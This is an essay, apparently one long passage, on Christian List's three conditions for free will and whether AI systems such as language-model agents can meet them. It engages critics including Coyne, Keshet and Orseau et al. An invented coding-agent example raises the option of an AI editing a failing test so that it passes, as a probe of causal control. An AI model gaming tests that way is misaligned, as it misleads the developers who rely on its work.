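# Christian List on whether AI systems can have free will

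## List's definition of free will and how he came to apply it to AI

Free will is the capacity to choose and control one's actions. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether humans have it, while legal systems tend to assume that they normally do. Far fewer people have asked whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system could have it. The philosopher Christian List has developed a detailed answer. On his account, an AI system has free will if it acts on beliefs and goals, has more than one course of action open to it, and controls what it does through those beliefs and goals. He argues that AI systems can in principle meet these conditions, but he does not claim that any current system meets them all.

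List is Professor of Philosophy and Decision Theory at LMU Munich, where he co-directs the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy. He started out in social choice theory, the formal study of how groups turn many votes or judgments into one. He told the physicist Sean Carroll on the podcast Mindscape that this gave him a "slightly non-standard" way into the subject of agency. He had studied non-human agents for years before he wrote about artificial ones. In *Group Agency* (2011), he and the philosopher Philip Pettit argue that firms, courts and even whole states can have goals and act on them as single agents.

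### The three conditions

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, sets out the definition as a checklist. Anything that has free will must satisfy three conditions:

- *Intentional agency*: it is an intentional agent, an entity that can act towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities*: it has different courses of action to choose from, each of which it could take.
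- *Causal control*: its intentional states are the difference-making causes of its actions.

List holds that an entity has free will if and only if it meets all three conditions, though he allows that the conditions may need "some fine-tuning".

On Mindscape, List said that his water bottle is not a candidate for free will because it is not an intentional agent. When a doctor taps his knee with a hammer, his leg shoots up because of some process in his body, not because he intends it to. When he lifts the bottle because he wants to, his arm moves when the intention is present and not when it is absent, so he has causal control over the movement. He added that openness alone would not be enough, because a system's present state could leave its behavior open even if the system had no goals and controlled nothing.

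In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* (2022), List says that splitting free will into parts makes it easier to investigate. The question "Do humans have free will?" is heated and hard to tackle directly, but one can look for evidence about whether humans are intentional agents, whether they have alternatives, and whether their mental states cause their actions. Sceptics about free will tend to attack one of these three points, so the definition also shows where a given sceptic disagrees. List credits a similar, earlier three-part definition to a 2001 book by Walter.

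List wants the definition to match distinctions that courts already draw. A judge attributes a crime to someone's free will if they planned it and carried it out in full possession of their faculties, but not if they harmed someone while sleepwalking. Judges also don't hold people who are intoxicated or acting out of compulsion responsible in the same way as competent adults. List thinks the planner and the competent adult normally meet all three conditions, while the sleepwalker, the intoxicated person and the compulsive person do not.

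List does not say which condition the sleepwalker and the drunk each fail. The sleepwalker is the easier case, because the body is not moved by an intention to do harm. The drunk is harder, because someone who gets drunk and starts a fight usually wants something and acts on it. The checklist excludes that person only if one reads a good deal into "sufficient control", the phrase List uses when he restates the third condition. The definition therefore handles clear cases well, but borderline ones depend on a judgment about how much control is enough.

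Philosophers disagree most about alternative possibilities. Some hold that an agent acts freely as long as it truly intends the action and counts as its author, even if it could not have done anything else. Daniel Dennett, the American philosopher whose work inspired much of List's, took this view in some of his writings. His example was Martin Luther, who supposedly said he could do no other when his accusers asked him to renounce his criticism of the Church. Dennett pointed out that people still regard Luther's stand as free. List responds that Luther could have recanted, but only by giving up his values, which he was not prepared to do. On this reading, Luther had a real choice and strongly endorsed one option. List also thinks that ordinary people picture a free choice as a fork in the road, and that a definition that doesn't require alternatives invites the complaint that it waters down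 free will.

### Two demands that List rejects

Sceptics often set stricter conditions for free will than those on List's checklist. Some require choices that escape or even overrule the laws of nature. Others require control over the whole causal history of an action, including everything that shaped the agent's personality, preferences and beliefs. No AI system could meet either demand, but List argues that no human could either. A judge deciding whether a defendant acted freely does not ask whether the defendant broke the laws of physics or designed their own character. If judges required that, nobody would be legally responsible for anything, and the idea of free will would lose its practical use.

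List also cites a passage in which Dennett describes the human body as roughly a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism. "We are each made of mindless robots and nothing else", Dennett wrote in 2003. If a person made of such parts can have free will, then running on mechanical parts does not rule out free will for an AI system.

This is a good reply to anyone who grants free will to humans but denies it to machines because they are mechanisms. It does not answer sceptics such as the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, who thinks that humans lack free will too. List acknowledges that his paper is not the place to answer scepticism in general, but he gives a reason to treat human free will as a working hypothesis. Economics, political science, anthropology and history all explain people as agents who make choices, and a social scientist who gave that up would have to explain voters in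 roughly the way physicists explain air molecules. He therefore concludes only that if humans have free will in this sense, a machine could have it too.

### Determinism, levels and supervenience

Four ideas from the wider debate run through List's argument.

Determinism is the thesis that, given a system's state and its laws, only one future is possible. If the physical universe is deterministic, then its state shortly after the Big Bang already fixed whether a given customer would order coffee or tea this morning, and the customer seems to have had no alternative. Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. In a survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, almost 60% of respondents called themselves compatibilists.

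List explained to Carroll that compatibilists usually take one of two approaches. Some drop the requirement of alternatives, as Dennett did with Luther. Others reinterpret "I could have had tea" to mean "I would have had tea if the world had been slightly different", for instance if I had wanted tea. List accepts neither approach. He wants to say that tea was open to him at the moment of choice, in the world as it was.

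List's own account relies on levels of description, which are ways of describing a system in more or less detail. One can describe a computer as electricity flowing through microchips, as a long series of binary operations, or as a piece of software, and these descriptions are compatible. For some AI systems there may also be an agential level, at which the system has beliefs, goals, options and choices. List compares free will to unemployment, which quantum mechanics has no term for, though it would be absurd to conclude that nobody is out of work. He thinks that looking for free will among particles or neurons is the same mistake. He also holds that a system can be deterministic at one level and not at another, which is how he hopes to show that an agent can have more than one possible course of action even if the underlying physics is deterministic.

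Supervenience connects the levels. The lower-level facts fix the higher-level facts, so no higher-level difference occurs without a lower-level one. List told Carroll that if you put every particle in place exactly as it is now, you would also have put the two of them in place, including their minds. By accepting this, he avoids adding anything ghostly to the physical world. But he denies that it makes the higher level dispensable. Suppose one taxi driver takes him to Victoria Station on Monday and another takes him to King's Cross on Tuesday. It would be extremely hard to say what the two trips have in common in terms of neurons and engine parts, but it is easy in terms of agency, because both drivers understood where he wanted to go and had a reason to take him there.

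He also gave a mathematical argument for the same point on Mindscape. Any language with a finite alphabet has only countably many expressions, meaning at most as many as there are natural numbers. In a system with infinitely many possible microstates, a higher-level property corresponds to the set of microstates in which the system has that property. An infinite collection of microstates has uncountably many subsets, which is more than the number of expressions in any such language, so almost all of these subsets have no description in the low-level language. List said it would be a "mega fluke" if the properties that matter to psychology all happened to be among the describable ones.

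List concedes that the fluke is possible and claims only to have shifted the burden of proof to the reductionist. A listener who commented on the episode pointed out a further weakness, which limits the argument's application to AI: it needs infinitely many states. A digital computer with a fixed memory has a finite number of memory states, so every set of them has a finite description in principle, even if nobody could write it out. The taxi example is better support in the case of artificial systems because it relies on what explains behaviour well and does not depend on counting.

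### From two pages in 2019 to the paper on AI

List first developed his account of free will for human beings. *Why free will is real* (List, 2019) defends free will as a higher-level phenomenon at the level of psychology, comparable to an ecosystem or an economy. The book discusses AI only in passing, on pages 156 and 157, which he later described as a brief anticipation of his argument. In May 2019, three and a half years before the release of ChatGPT, an interviewer asked him whether machines or corporations could have free will, in Nautilus' *Yes, Determinists, There Is Free Will* (2019). List answered that there was "no conceptual reason" why sophisticated AI systems could not have it, but he set aside whether the systems of the time were advanced enough.

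The few people who had written on the subject before List mostly reached more negative conclusions, partly because they set stricter requirements for free will. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders (2004) tied free will to special, human-like internal states. Farnsworth (2017), in *Can a Robot Have Free Will?*, argued that present-day robots lack free will mainly because they are not "Kantian wholes", organisationally closed systems such as living organisms. Manuel and Lenore Blum (2022) defined free will as the ability to violate physics, so by their definition a deterministic machine can believe it has free will but cannot have it. The closest precursor, by List's account, is the philosopher John Maier's essay *Artificial Intelligence and Free Will* (2023). Using a definition borrowed from decision theory, the formal study of choice, Maier held that an agent has free will if it faces several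 options and really chooses among them. He concluded that a suitably sophisticated AI probably has free will.

List posted the first version of his paper on PhilSci-Archive, a preprint server for the philosophy of science, on 5 December 2024. In it, List (2024) proposed asking whether it is "explanatorily indispensable" to view a system as an agent that has alternatives and controls its actions. In the March 2025 revision, he required only "good explanatory reasons" to view it that way. He also took his method from Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of explaining a system by ascribing beliefs and goals to it, which he had mentioned only in passing in the first version.

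List presented the work at the Australian National University in April 2025 and at a conference in Istanbul in June. He deposited the final text on 8 August, and the journal *Synthese* published it that year. In the final introduction, unlike in the March version, he wrote that his aim is "not so much to settle the question" for present-day systems "but rather to set out the criteria for free will in AI".

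Frank Martela, a Finnish philosopher and psychology researcher, applied List's three conditions to actual systems. He examined two agents that run on large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, and found that generative AI already meets all three conditions, according to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*. In a footnote, List called Martela's approach broadly consistent with his own but said that his own focus was on the framework, not on that claim. List also chose not to call the result "functional" free will, as Martela does, because the label might suggest a lesser kind.

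In 2026 List took the argument to wider audiences. He gave a talk at the University of Hong Kong on 6 March, and in the abstract of *Can Artificial Agents Have Free Will?* (2026) he described corporations and AI systems as two kinds of artificial agent that can have free will. His conversation with Carroll followed as episode 354 of Mindscape, which the podcast's *Podcast Archives* date to 18 May. There List called his three criteria "portable", meaning that they can be applied to a chimpanzee, a company or a language model. He thought chimpanzees meet the criteria but was more guarded about AI. He said the criteria might one day oblige people to accept that some sophisticated systems have free will, but "I don't know whether now or in the future".

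## When an AI system counts as an intentional agent

On List's account, only intentional agents are candidates for free will, so we first need to settle which systems are agents. List (2019), in *the naturalistic case for free will part 2*, rules out rocks, tomatoes, armchairs and stoves. AI systems are harder to classify, and List does this using Dennett's method with one important change.

### Dennett's intentional stance and List's change to it

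An astronomer predicts where a planet will be next month by calculating from a physical model, which Dennett called taking the physical stance. This approach doesn't work for predicting people. On Mindscape, List pointed out that he and Carroll had agreed on a time for their conversation weeks earlier, and that each could rely on the other to turn up. Someone who tracked only the molecules in their bodies could not have predicted that they would. Someone taking the intentional stance could predict it easily, by assuming that both men wanted to talk and knew the agreed time.

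Dennett holds that a system is an agent if treating it as one lets us predict it "usefully and voluminously", and that there is nothing more to agency than this. List objects that this makes agency depend largely on the observer. He wants agency to be a real feature of the system, so he treats a successful intentional explanation as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists in. He compares such an explanation to a driving licence, which is evidence that someone can drive but is not the ability itself. He also draws a comparison with gravity and electromagnetism, where the evidence that the forces exist is that theories that include them explain physical systems well.

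For List, agency depends on what a system's internal states do. An agent has beliefs, which represent how things are, and desires, which represent a target state or rank possible states, and it acts on both.

List has changed his standard for how good the explanation has to be. In the March 2025 revision, he relaxed "explanatorily indispensable" to "good explanatory reasons", but in the 2026 interview he returned to indispensability, calling it a "very good, strong indicator" of real agency. The two standards are compatible if evidence comes in different strengths, and List writes in the final paper that an intentional explanation counts for more when it is necessary. But the choice of threshold matters a lot for borderline systems, because we can explain many things well by treating them as agents, but far fewer can be explained only that way.

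### The thermostat and the chess computer

A thermostat is the standard borderline case. One can say that it "believes" the room is too cold, "desires" a certain temperature and "chooses" to turn on the heating, but describing it as a switch that turns the heating on below a set temperature and off above it seems to leave nothing out.

List also describes a chess computer in two ways. In the first, the computer is an agent that considers every legal move, scores each one with an objective function that encodes its goal, and picks the best. In the second, it is a deterministic system whose states are board positions, with a rule that takes each position to exactly one next position. The second description leaves out goals and options but yields the same moves.

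List concludes that we should not ascribe free will to either machine. The non-agential descriptions work and are "by some standards simpler", so calling the machines agents would credit them with richer capacities than they plausibly have. In the final paper, List ascribes free will only when the agential view is "explanatorily clearly superior". He thinks it often is for humans, and would be for an AI system so complex that non-intentional explanations were "practically infeasible".

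This is convincing for the thermostat but less so for the chess computer. A table with a move for every possible position would state the rule that takes each position to the next, but it would be too long for anyone to write out. The program's code states the rule much more briefly, but it contains the objective function. List acknowledges in a footnote that if the rule has to refer to the objective function, one might argue that we are still, in effect, using the language of choice.

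If explanatory success is only evidence of agency, a system could fail List's test and still be an agent, just as many people without a driving licence can drive. The test therefore gives a reason not to call the chess computer an agent, but does not show that the computer isn't one.

### Comparing the two descriptions mathematically

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this comparison into a calculation. They describe a "device" by how it maps inputs to outputs, and an "agent" by the function it optimises. Given a record of a system's behaviour, the observer works out how probable that behaviour is on average across a set of possible devices (call this D) and across a set of possible agents (A). If the observer starts out neutral between the two, Bayes' rule gives:

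P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle is a device, its next move depends only on its last move and on what is in front of it. If it is an agent, it heads for one of the balloons, with some errors. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better description.

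| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps (36 would do) | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Changes target midway; agents may switch goals | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
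| The same path; agents may not switch goals | 64.49 | 92.14 | Device |
| Moves at random | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, narrowly |

When the triangle goes straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description is more than 900 times as probable as the device description. The triangle that takes almost twice as many steps as it needs still counts as an agent, so clumsiness doesn't rule out agency.

The two rows for the triangle that changes target are the most awkward for List, because the path is the same in both but the verdict depends on whether the observer allows for agents that change their minds. The wall-follower raises a similar worry. Someone might say it "wants to avoid walls", but no agent in the comparison had that goal, so the calculation did not include that explanation. Orseau and colleagues accept that their probability is subjective and depends on the observer's background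 knowledge, which puts them closer to Dennett than to List.

They also disagree with List about game-playing programs. They put the thermostat "on the knife edge" because its two descriptions are about equally simple. But they think there is a strong case for taking the intentional stance toward AlphaGo's policy network, which can pick a strong move in go without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is short. By that standard, a good chess program is a better candidate for agency than List allows.

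These experiments used only a toy world. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) attempts a related measurement in more complex environments and also examines a system's internal workings. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) is more sceptical, treating the intentional stance as optional and holding that there are generally many ways to interpret a given system as an agent. It also questions whether one can separate agents from non-agents, even in principle, by asking whether their behaviour is optimal for some task. Dennett could accept this, but it is a bigger problem for List, who thinks there is a fact about which systems are agents and needs a way to find evidence of it.

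### Do language models have beliefs?

A one-line rule can replace a thermostat but not a large language model. The usual objection to calling such a model an agent is that it has no stable internal states that work like beliefs. It may give two users opposite answers depending on how they phrase the question. In 2021 Emily Bender and colleagues called such models "stochastic parrots", meaning that their outputs fit their inputs only statistically.

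List replies to the parrot objection with an argument from the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann. Training makes a model better at predicting the next token (a word or part of one). Truth isn't part of that objective, but an accurate picture of the world could help with prediction, so training might produce one as a byproduct. Similarly, accurate beliefs help people invest money or get from Prague to Toronto, even though truth isn't their goal. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that it is "largely an empirical matter" whether language models have beliefs. Their argument undercuts the parrot objection insofar as it relies on how models are trained, but it doesn't show that any particular model has beliefs.

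List cites as evidence a 2023 study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who looked inside language models for representations of space and time, using data on places, historical figures and news headlines. The representations they found stayed consistent across different prompts and covered different kinds of things, such as cities and landmarks, in a unified way. Some individual neurons reliably encoded coordinates in space or time. Gurnee and Tegmark cautiously suggested that the models had "basic ingredients of a world model".

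That work is now three years old, and a map of where cities are falls short of a belief. Other researchers have looked for "truth directions", patterns in a model's internal activity that separate true statements from false ones. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) examines whether these directions stay consistent under logical transformations of a statement and whether they carry over to answering questions. Such consistency matters for List's purposes because an internal state that marked both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true would not function as a belief.

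All of this concerns beliefs, but an intentional agent also needs goals, and List offers less support for those. He cites Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, which describes AI systems as ones that "create and pursue goals", but that is a general statement, not a finding about any model.

Carroll told List that a language model might give reasons for its answer if asked, but that he was not at all convinced the reasons would be accurate. List's test doesn't depend on the reasons a model gives, because it concerns what an outside observer needs in order to explain the model's behaviour.

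### Which entity would be the agent?

List says that free will would belong to the AI system as a whole, not to the physical device that implements it, just as we say that a person has free will, not that their brain does. He agrees that it sounds odd to say that a smartphone could acquire free will by running an app. In the December 2024 draft, he applied this view to robots and self-driving cars, where the agent would be the entire embodied system.

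It is less clear how long such an agent lasts. Carroll pointed out on Mindscape that a user can immediately change a language model's personality by telling it to be more impetuous or more conservative. List thought this was a good point, but said some systems are more stable than others and companies such as Anthropic put a lot of work into their models' personalities. If a system is volatile enough, he said, the meaningful units of agency may be "very short-lived time slices". One copy of the software could then host a long series of brief agents.

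### Martela's case for present-day agents

Martela thinks that some AI systems already qualify as intentional agents. His 2025 paper is about agents that combine a language model with units for memory, planning and execution. Such a system sets itself goals, breaks them into plans and adjusts its tactics in response to feedback. His two examples are Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional assassin drone that, according to Aalto University, has the cognitive functions of today's unmanned aircraft. He argues that the best "and only viable" way to explain their behaviour is to assume that they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions. He calls this "functional free will". He does not claim that they are conscious, or that they have "physical free will", in which intentions would alter physical chains of cause and effect.

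List, who offers criteria and not a verdict on current systems, also rejects the split between functional and physical free will. He thinks free will exists only at the agential level, so there is no physical kind for the functional kind to fall short of. (He is not entirely strict about the word: he told Carroll that some AI systems might have free will in a "functionalist sense".)

"Only viable" is a strong claim. Spitenik is invented, so it can illustrate the three conditions but can't provide evidence that any machine meets them. Voyager is real, but engineers built it from parts with known functions and can explain much of its behaviour by what each part does. Dennett called this taking the design stance, which means predicting what a thing will do by assuming that it works as designed. Orseau and colleagues leave the design stance out of their comparison, but for an engineered system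 it is probably the most serious rival to the intentional stance, and Martela's argument needs to rule it out. He could reply that a planning unit has to plan for something, so the engineers' explanation still relies on goals.

### Indispensable for whom?

Something "practically infeasible" for one observer may be easy for another. *Agents and Devices* makes this precise mathematically. An observer with unlimited computing power loses little by describing every agent as a device, because the device description can include a general program that works out what an agent with a given goal would do. This makes the description longer by at most the length of that program. The agential description gains a large advantage only if the observer also has to count computing time. But then everything may look like an agent, so Orseau and colleagues suggest handicapping the agent descriptions. So if indispensability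 means that we couldn't manage without the agential description, it partly reflects our own limits.

Suppose interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, could explain everything a language model does from its low-level mechanisms. List can say that the model wouldn't stop being an agent, because losing one piece of evidence for agency doesn't remove the agency. Interpretability might even provide better evidence. If researchers found stable states that represent the world and a target, and that steer what the model does, they would have found what List's definition describes. If they searched thoroughly and found no such states, that would count against agency, even if it felt natural to talk about the model's beliefs.

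List told Carroll that higher-level descriptions leave out detail to separate patterns from noise, not just because we can't compute it all. Even a complete account of the neurons of his two taxi drivers might not show what their trips had in common. On this reading, the agential level would be useful even to an observer who could calculate everything.

On the pattern reading, however, the chess computer also counts as an intentional agent, because its moves across thousands of positions share a tendency towards winning that a position-by-position rule doesn't capture. List seems to need the practical reading of indispensability to exclude the chess computer, and the pattern reading to ensure that agents would still count as agents if we had better tools. His paper doesn't choose between the two readings.

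### Keshet's objection: derived intentionality

Some critics think that no amount of explanatory success could show that a language model is an agent. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that these models lack the right kind of intentionality, the philosophers' term for the way a thought is about something. When a person thinks "there is a dog in the yard," the thought is about a dog for that person, who is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer that reads 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way, and a wrong reading means that it is malfunctioning rather than mistaken. Keshet calls the person's intentionality intrinsic and the thermometer's derived, and says that language models have only the derived kind.

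Keshet's case rests partly on how the models work. They are trained to capture statistical regularities in language, not truth, and models that learn only from text connect words to other words, never to the world. Keshet thinks that adding images or sound has so far been of limited help. Models that "reason" may generate several answers and select one by likelihood, consistency or an external score, but they don't recognise reasons as reasons. A model may also state that one ought to keep promises and later justify breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two. Keshet replies to Dennett's followers that treating a system as if it had beliefs doesn't make those beliefs meaningful for the system.

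List agrees that being interpretable as an agent is not the same as being one, and he has answers to much of the rest. Describing a model as turning inputs into probabilities at one level doesn't rule out beliefs at a higher level, just as describing a person's neurons doesn't rule out that person's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann's point applies to the training objective, and Gurnee and Tegmark's results suggest that a model can learn from text where cities are. If "meaningful for the system" means that the system has experiences, List doesn't require that for agency. He can also accept Keshet's main conclusion, that language models are not morally responsible, because he thinks moral responsibility requires more than free will.

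But List's comparison with gravity doesn't answer one version of the worry. Explanatory success is good evidence for gravity partly because no rival theory explains the same facts as well without it. A language model's output has an obvious rival explanation. The model learns from enormous amounts of text by people who have beliefs and goals, so one would expect its output to make sense in those terms even if it had none of its own. That makes fluent, apparently purposeful conversation weaker evidence of agency in a chatbot than purposeful behaviour is in a chimpanzee, which didn't learn to behave that way by predicting human writing.

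## Whether a deterministic program can choose otherwise and control its actions

If an AI system counts as an intentional agent, List thinks it can also meet his other two conditions for free will, alternative possibilities and causal control, even if its algorithm allows only one next state from each state of the machine. Such an algorithm seems to leave the system nothing to choose.

### From explanation to options

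List's argument for alternative possibilities starts from how people explain actions. According to List, an intentional explanation assumes that the agent has several options, evaluates them in light of its goals (slowly or by instinct), and picks one on that basis. Such explanations usually answer the question "why this rather than that?" An investigator who asks why a self-driving car went through a junction rather than stopping, for example, presupposes that the car could have stopped.

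The argument, applied to AI, goes like this:

1. An intentional explanation of a system's behaviour assumes that the system chooses between options.
2. For some AI systems, the best explanation is an intentional one.
3. If our best explanations rely on an assumption, we have provisional reason to believe it.
4. So we have provisional reason to believe that some AI systems have alternative possibilities.

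The second premise depends on the indispensability test, so any doubts about that test also apply to the premise. List supports the third premise by extending his comparison with gravity, arguing that if explanatory success is evidence that a force exists, it is also evidence that options exist.

List (2024) defends the first premise in more detail in *Decision theory presupposes free will*. Decision theorists draw an agent's situation as a tree that branches wherever the agent has a choice. At a given branching point, an outcome is possible if it occurs on at least one path that matches the agent's actual path up to that point. Decision theorists then classify some of the possible paths as rational. If only one path were ever possible, they would have no alternatives to select from, and advice to take a different path would be impossible to follow.

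List also asks what choice data would mean if nobody had options. Suppose someone takes the apple when offered an apple, a banana and a coconut, and takes the banana when offered only the banana and the coconut. Economists read this as a record of what the person chose from each menu. Someone who denies that there are options has to say something like "when the person falsely believed that all three fruits were possible, only the apple was". That turns a record of behaviour into a claim about false beliefs, which nobody can observe directly. Saying that the banana was available to Alice because Bob would have taken it in the same situation seems to bring options back in, since it is hard to say what makes the situation the same other than that both had the same fruits available.

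This shows that decision theory is very awkward without options, but not that the options have to be open in any deep sense. *No Easy Compatibilism* (2025), a critique of List and two other philosophers, objects that these sciences need only options that are open as far as anyone knows. A chess program also works from a menu of legal moves, and List doesn't credit it with free will. So having a menu isn't enough, and the argument depends mostly on the claim that no other kind of explanation works as well.

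### Does the second condition add anything to the first?

If every intentional explanation assumes options, then a system that passes List's test for agency seems to pass his test for alternatives automatically. List comes close to accepting this. In *Agential possibilities* (2023), he agrees with the philosopher Helen Steward that to act is to settle something that was not yet settled. For example, when he chose coffee over tea, he settled what he would drink that morning. If this had been settled since the Big Bang, there would have been nothing left for him to do.

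An agent can still fail to meet the condition on particular occasions. List's version of Steward's view requires only that an agent *sometimes* faces a choice. A software agent that normally has many options might sometimes have permission to run only one command. It would still be an agent, but it would not be choosing freely at that moment.

The condition also rules out the weaker idea of freedom behind Dennett's reading of Martin Luther, that Luther acted freely even though he could do nothing else. Under that idea, a program with only one possible course of action could also be free, as long as that course suited its goals. List holds that Luther could have recanted, and he supports this reading with a distinction he and the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz draw between the options that are possible for an agent and those the agent can endorse.

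### An open choice in a deterministic program

*Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (2014) gave the first full account of how List reconciles options with determinism. A toy machine with four microstates can illustrate the account. A microstate is a complete low-level description, such as the full contents of a computer's memory. A macrostate is a coarser description, such as what the system believes and wants.

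| Microstate now | Macrostate now | Microstate next | Macrostate next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3 | B |
| 2 | A | 4 | C |

Microstate 1 always leads to 3, and microstate 2 always leads to 4, so the machine is deterministic at the low level. But 1 and 2 both belong to macrostate A, which can lead to either B or C, so the machine has two possible futures at the higher level. In a real program, two runs might involve the same beliefs and goals but differ in some detail, such as the value of an internal counter, that later makes them diverge.

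List uses a larger diagram with five moments in time. None of its physical histories branches, but when he groups the physical states into coarser ones, one starting point has three possible futures. On Mindscape he described a more extreme thought experiment, devised with Marcus Pivato, in which a system has infinitely many levels and is deterministic at the odd-numbered levels and indeterministic at the even-numbered ones. It makes no sense to ask whether such a system is deterministic without specifying a level.

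List thinks the openness is real and doesn't just reflect our ignorance of which microstate the machine is in. Carroll suggested that a coin toss is open at the human level because he doesn't know how the coin will land. List agreed that the toss is open but rejected that reason. Scientists get their best account of coin tosses by treating them as chancy, and List thinks we should take that account as literally as particle physics, just as we accept that unemployment is real.

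One worry is that openness of this kind is very easy to produce. If we describe a thermostat only as "on", it might be on or off a minute later, because we left out the temperature. List therefore needs a way to decide which coarse descriptions count, and he counts the ones our best explanations use.

Even then, an open outcome is not enough for a choice. In List's example, if a random quantum event in someone's brain led them to have coffee instead of tea, the outcome would have been open, but the person would not have chosen it.

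### Predictable choices

List doesn't drink alcohol, and his friends can predict that he won't order it. He says he still has a choice whenever he looks at a drinks menu, because he could order wine, even though he prefers not to. Being unpredictable wouldn't make him freer, since solar flares are hard to predict and the sun has no free will.

List distinguishes nomological from rational prediction. An astronomer who predicts an eclipse from the laws of motion makes a nomological prediction, and if the model is right, nothing else can happen. List's friends make a rational prediction when they predict what he will do by working out what he has most reason to do, and his other options remain possible. He argues that only nomological prediction threatens free will, and only if we could also do without intentional explanations.

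This matters more for software than for people. An engineer can save a program's exact state, run a copy on the same input and see what the original will do, without considering its reasons. That is a nomological prediction, and for a deterministic program it could be perfect. List can reply that the copy shows what the program will do but not why, so the intentional explanation may still be needed. But his drinks menu example doesn't settle the matter, because his friends rely on his preferences and the engineer doesn't have to.

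### Causal control

List's third condition is that the agent's intentional states make the difference to what it does. He spells this out with two counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen if things were different. A mental state is the difference-making cause of an action if:

- without that state, the agent would not perform the action; and
- with that state, in other similar circumstances, the agent would also perform it.

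When a committee member raises his arm to vote "yes", his intention to vote that way accounts for the action better than the exact state of his neurons does. Without the intention he wouldn't raise his arm, and with it he would, even if he were sitting in a different chair. But it is false that he wouldn't raise his arm without that exact neural state, because if one neuron had fired slightly differently, he would probably still have intended to vote "yes" and raised his arm.

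List puts the same idea in terms of control variables, the quantities one can change to produce systematic changes in something else. Giving a committee member information or a motive is usually a better way to change their vote than interfering with their brain. An AI system can have causal control if some of the control variables for its actions are states that represent the world or a goal, rather than all being in the low-level algorithm.

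### An invented case: the coding agent

In an invented case that List does not discuss, a coding agent is working on the software for an online shop. A test fails because a function rounds prices down instead of to the nearest cent. The agent can edit both the function and the test, so it could repair the function or change the test's expected value. It repairs the function.

A natural explanation is that the agent believed the function was wrong and wanted the shop to charge the right prices. This explains why it repaired the function rather than editing the test, which assumes it could have edited the test. The file permissions show only that nothing outside the agent prevented that edit. On List's account, the agent could have made either edit if the best description of its beliefs, goals and surroundings was compatible with each.

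Causal control is easier to check. A developer could tell the agent that only a passing test matters and see whether it edits the test. The developer could then restore the original goal, rename the function, reorder the files and see whether the agent still makes the repair. If the agent edited whichever file it opened first, the order of the files would be controlling its action, and it would fail the third condition even if its stated reasons were sensible.

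Changing the instructions alters the agent's internal states only indirectly, but interpretability researchers can sometimes change those states directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this while studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. The first line of one couplet ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, the researchers found internal activity representing the word "rabbit", and the line ended with that word. When they suppressed this activity, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. When they added a representation of "green", it ended the line with "green".

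Applying this result to free will is not List's idea, but the experiment closely matches his first counterfactual because the behaviour changed when the researchers removed the state. This is good evidence that a representation can be a control variable in a language model. But a planned rhyme is very different from a goal such as charging customers the right price.

### Is the openness only ignorance?

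The biologist Jerry Coyne thinks that List's argument fails at the first step. In *Once more* (Why Evolution Is True, 2019), he points out that a person who is about to choose is in one physical state, not several. Suppose a robber is pointing a gun at a cashier who refuses to hand over the money. Perhaps many different histories could have led to that scene, but only the actual arrangement of particles matters now, and it has one future (apart from quantum chance, which gives the robber no control). Similarly, if the toy machine is in microstate 1, it will go to B, and it makes no difference that microstate 2 would have led to C.

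*No Easy Compatibilism* makes a similar objection using a video game. The player seems to have two possible next moves, but the underlying code is in a state that leads to only one of them. A player who found this out would be right to conclude that the other move had never been a genuine alternative. The example applies almost literally to an AI system, because the system runs on code.

List replies that Coyne has switched levels of description. Coyne asks what is possible given the microstate, but List argues that when we ask what an agent can do, we should hold fixed only what the agential description includes. In his critique, Coyne quotes List's claim that the right frame of reference is "our best theory of human agency", not fundamental physics.

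The dispute is therefore about which facts to hold fixed, and the toy machine can't settle it. In *On the Foundations of the Problem of Free Will*, Galeazzi and Rendsvig accept that List's two-level model is consistent but argue that it falls short philosophically. *No Easy Compatibilism* adds that List, like more traditional compatibilists, must let some facts about the past vary, and that he doesn't explain why this is acceptable.

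I think this last point is a serious problem for him, given what he says about other compatibilists. He complains that they show only that he would have had tea if the world had been slightly different. But in his own model, the machine reaches C only if its microstate is slightly different. He can reply that his rivals change the agent's desires, while he keeps the agent's beliefs and desires the same and varies only details that make no difference at that level. That is an improvement, but a smaller one than his talk of real openness suggests.

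### The atomic slit

Wright, in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, argues that physical facts limit what people can do even when we describe them as agents. Suppose you live in London and decide on Friday that you could visit a friend in Manchester the next day, but you end up staying at home. If determinism is true, the atoms in your body were always going to be in London on Saturday, and you can't go to Manchester without them.

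To show that this doesn't just confuse two levels, Wright describes a deterministic machine that fires atoms at a slit. A red light comes on if an atom goes through, and a green light if it hits the surrounding surface. Someone who sees only the lights would say that either could come on. Wright then adds a detector that measures each atom's velocity after release, and a table, compiled from many earlier firings, that shows which velocities lead to which light. Once the detector and table show that an atom will go through, it seems wrong to insist that the green light could still come on.

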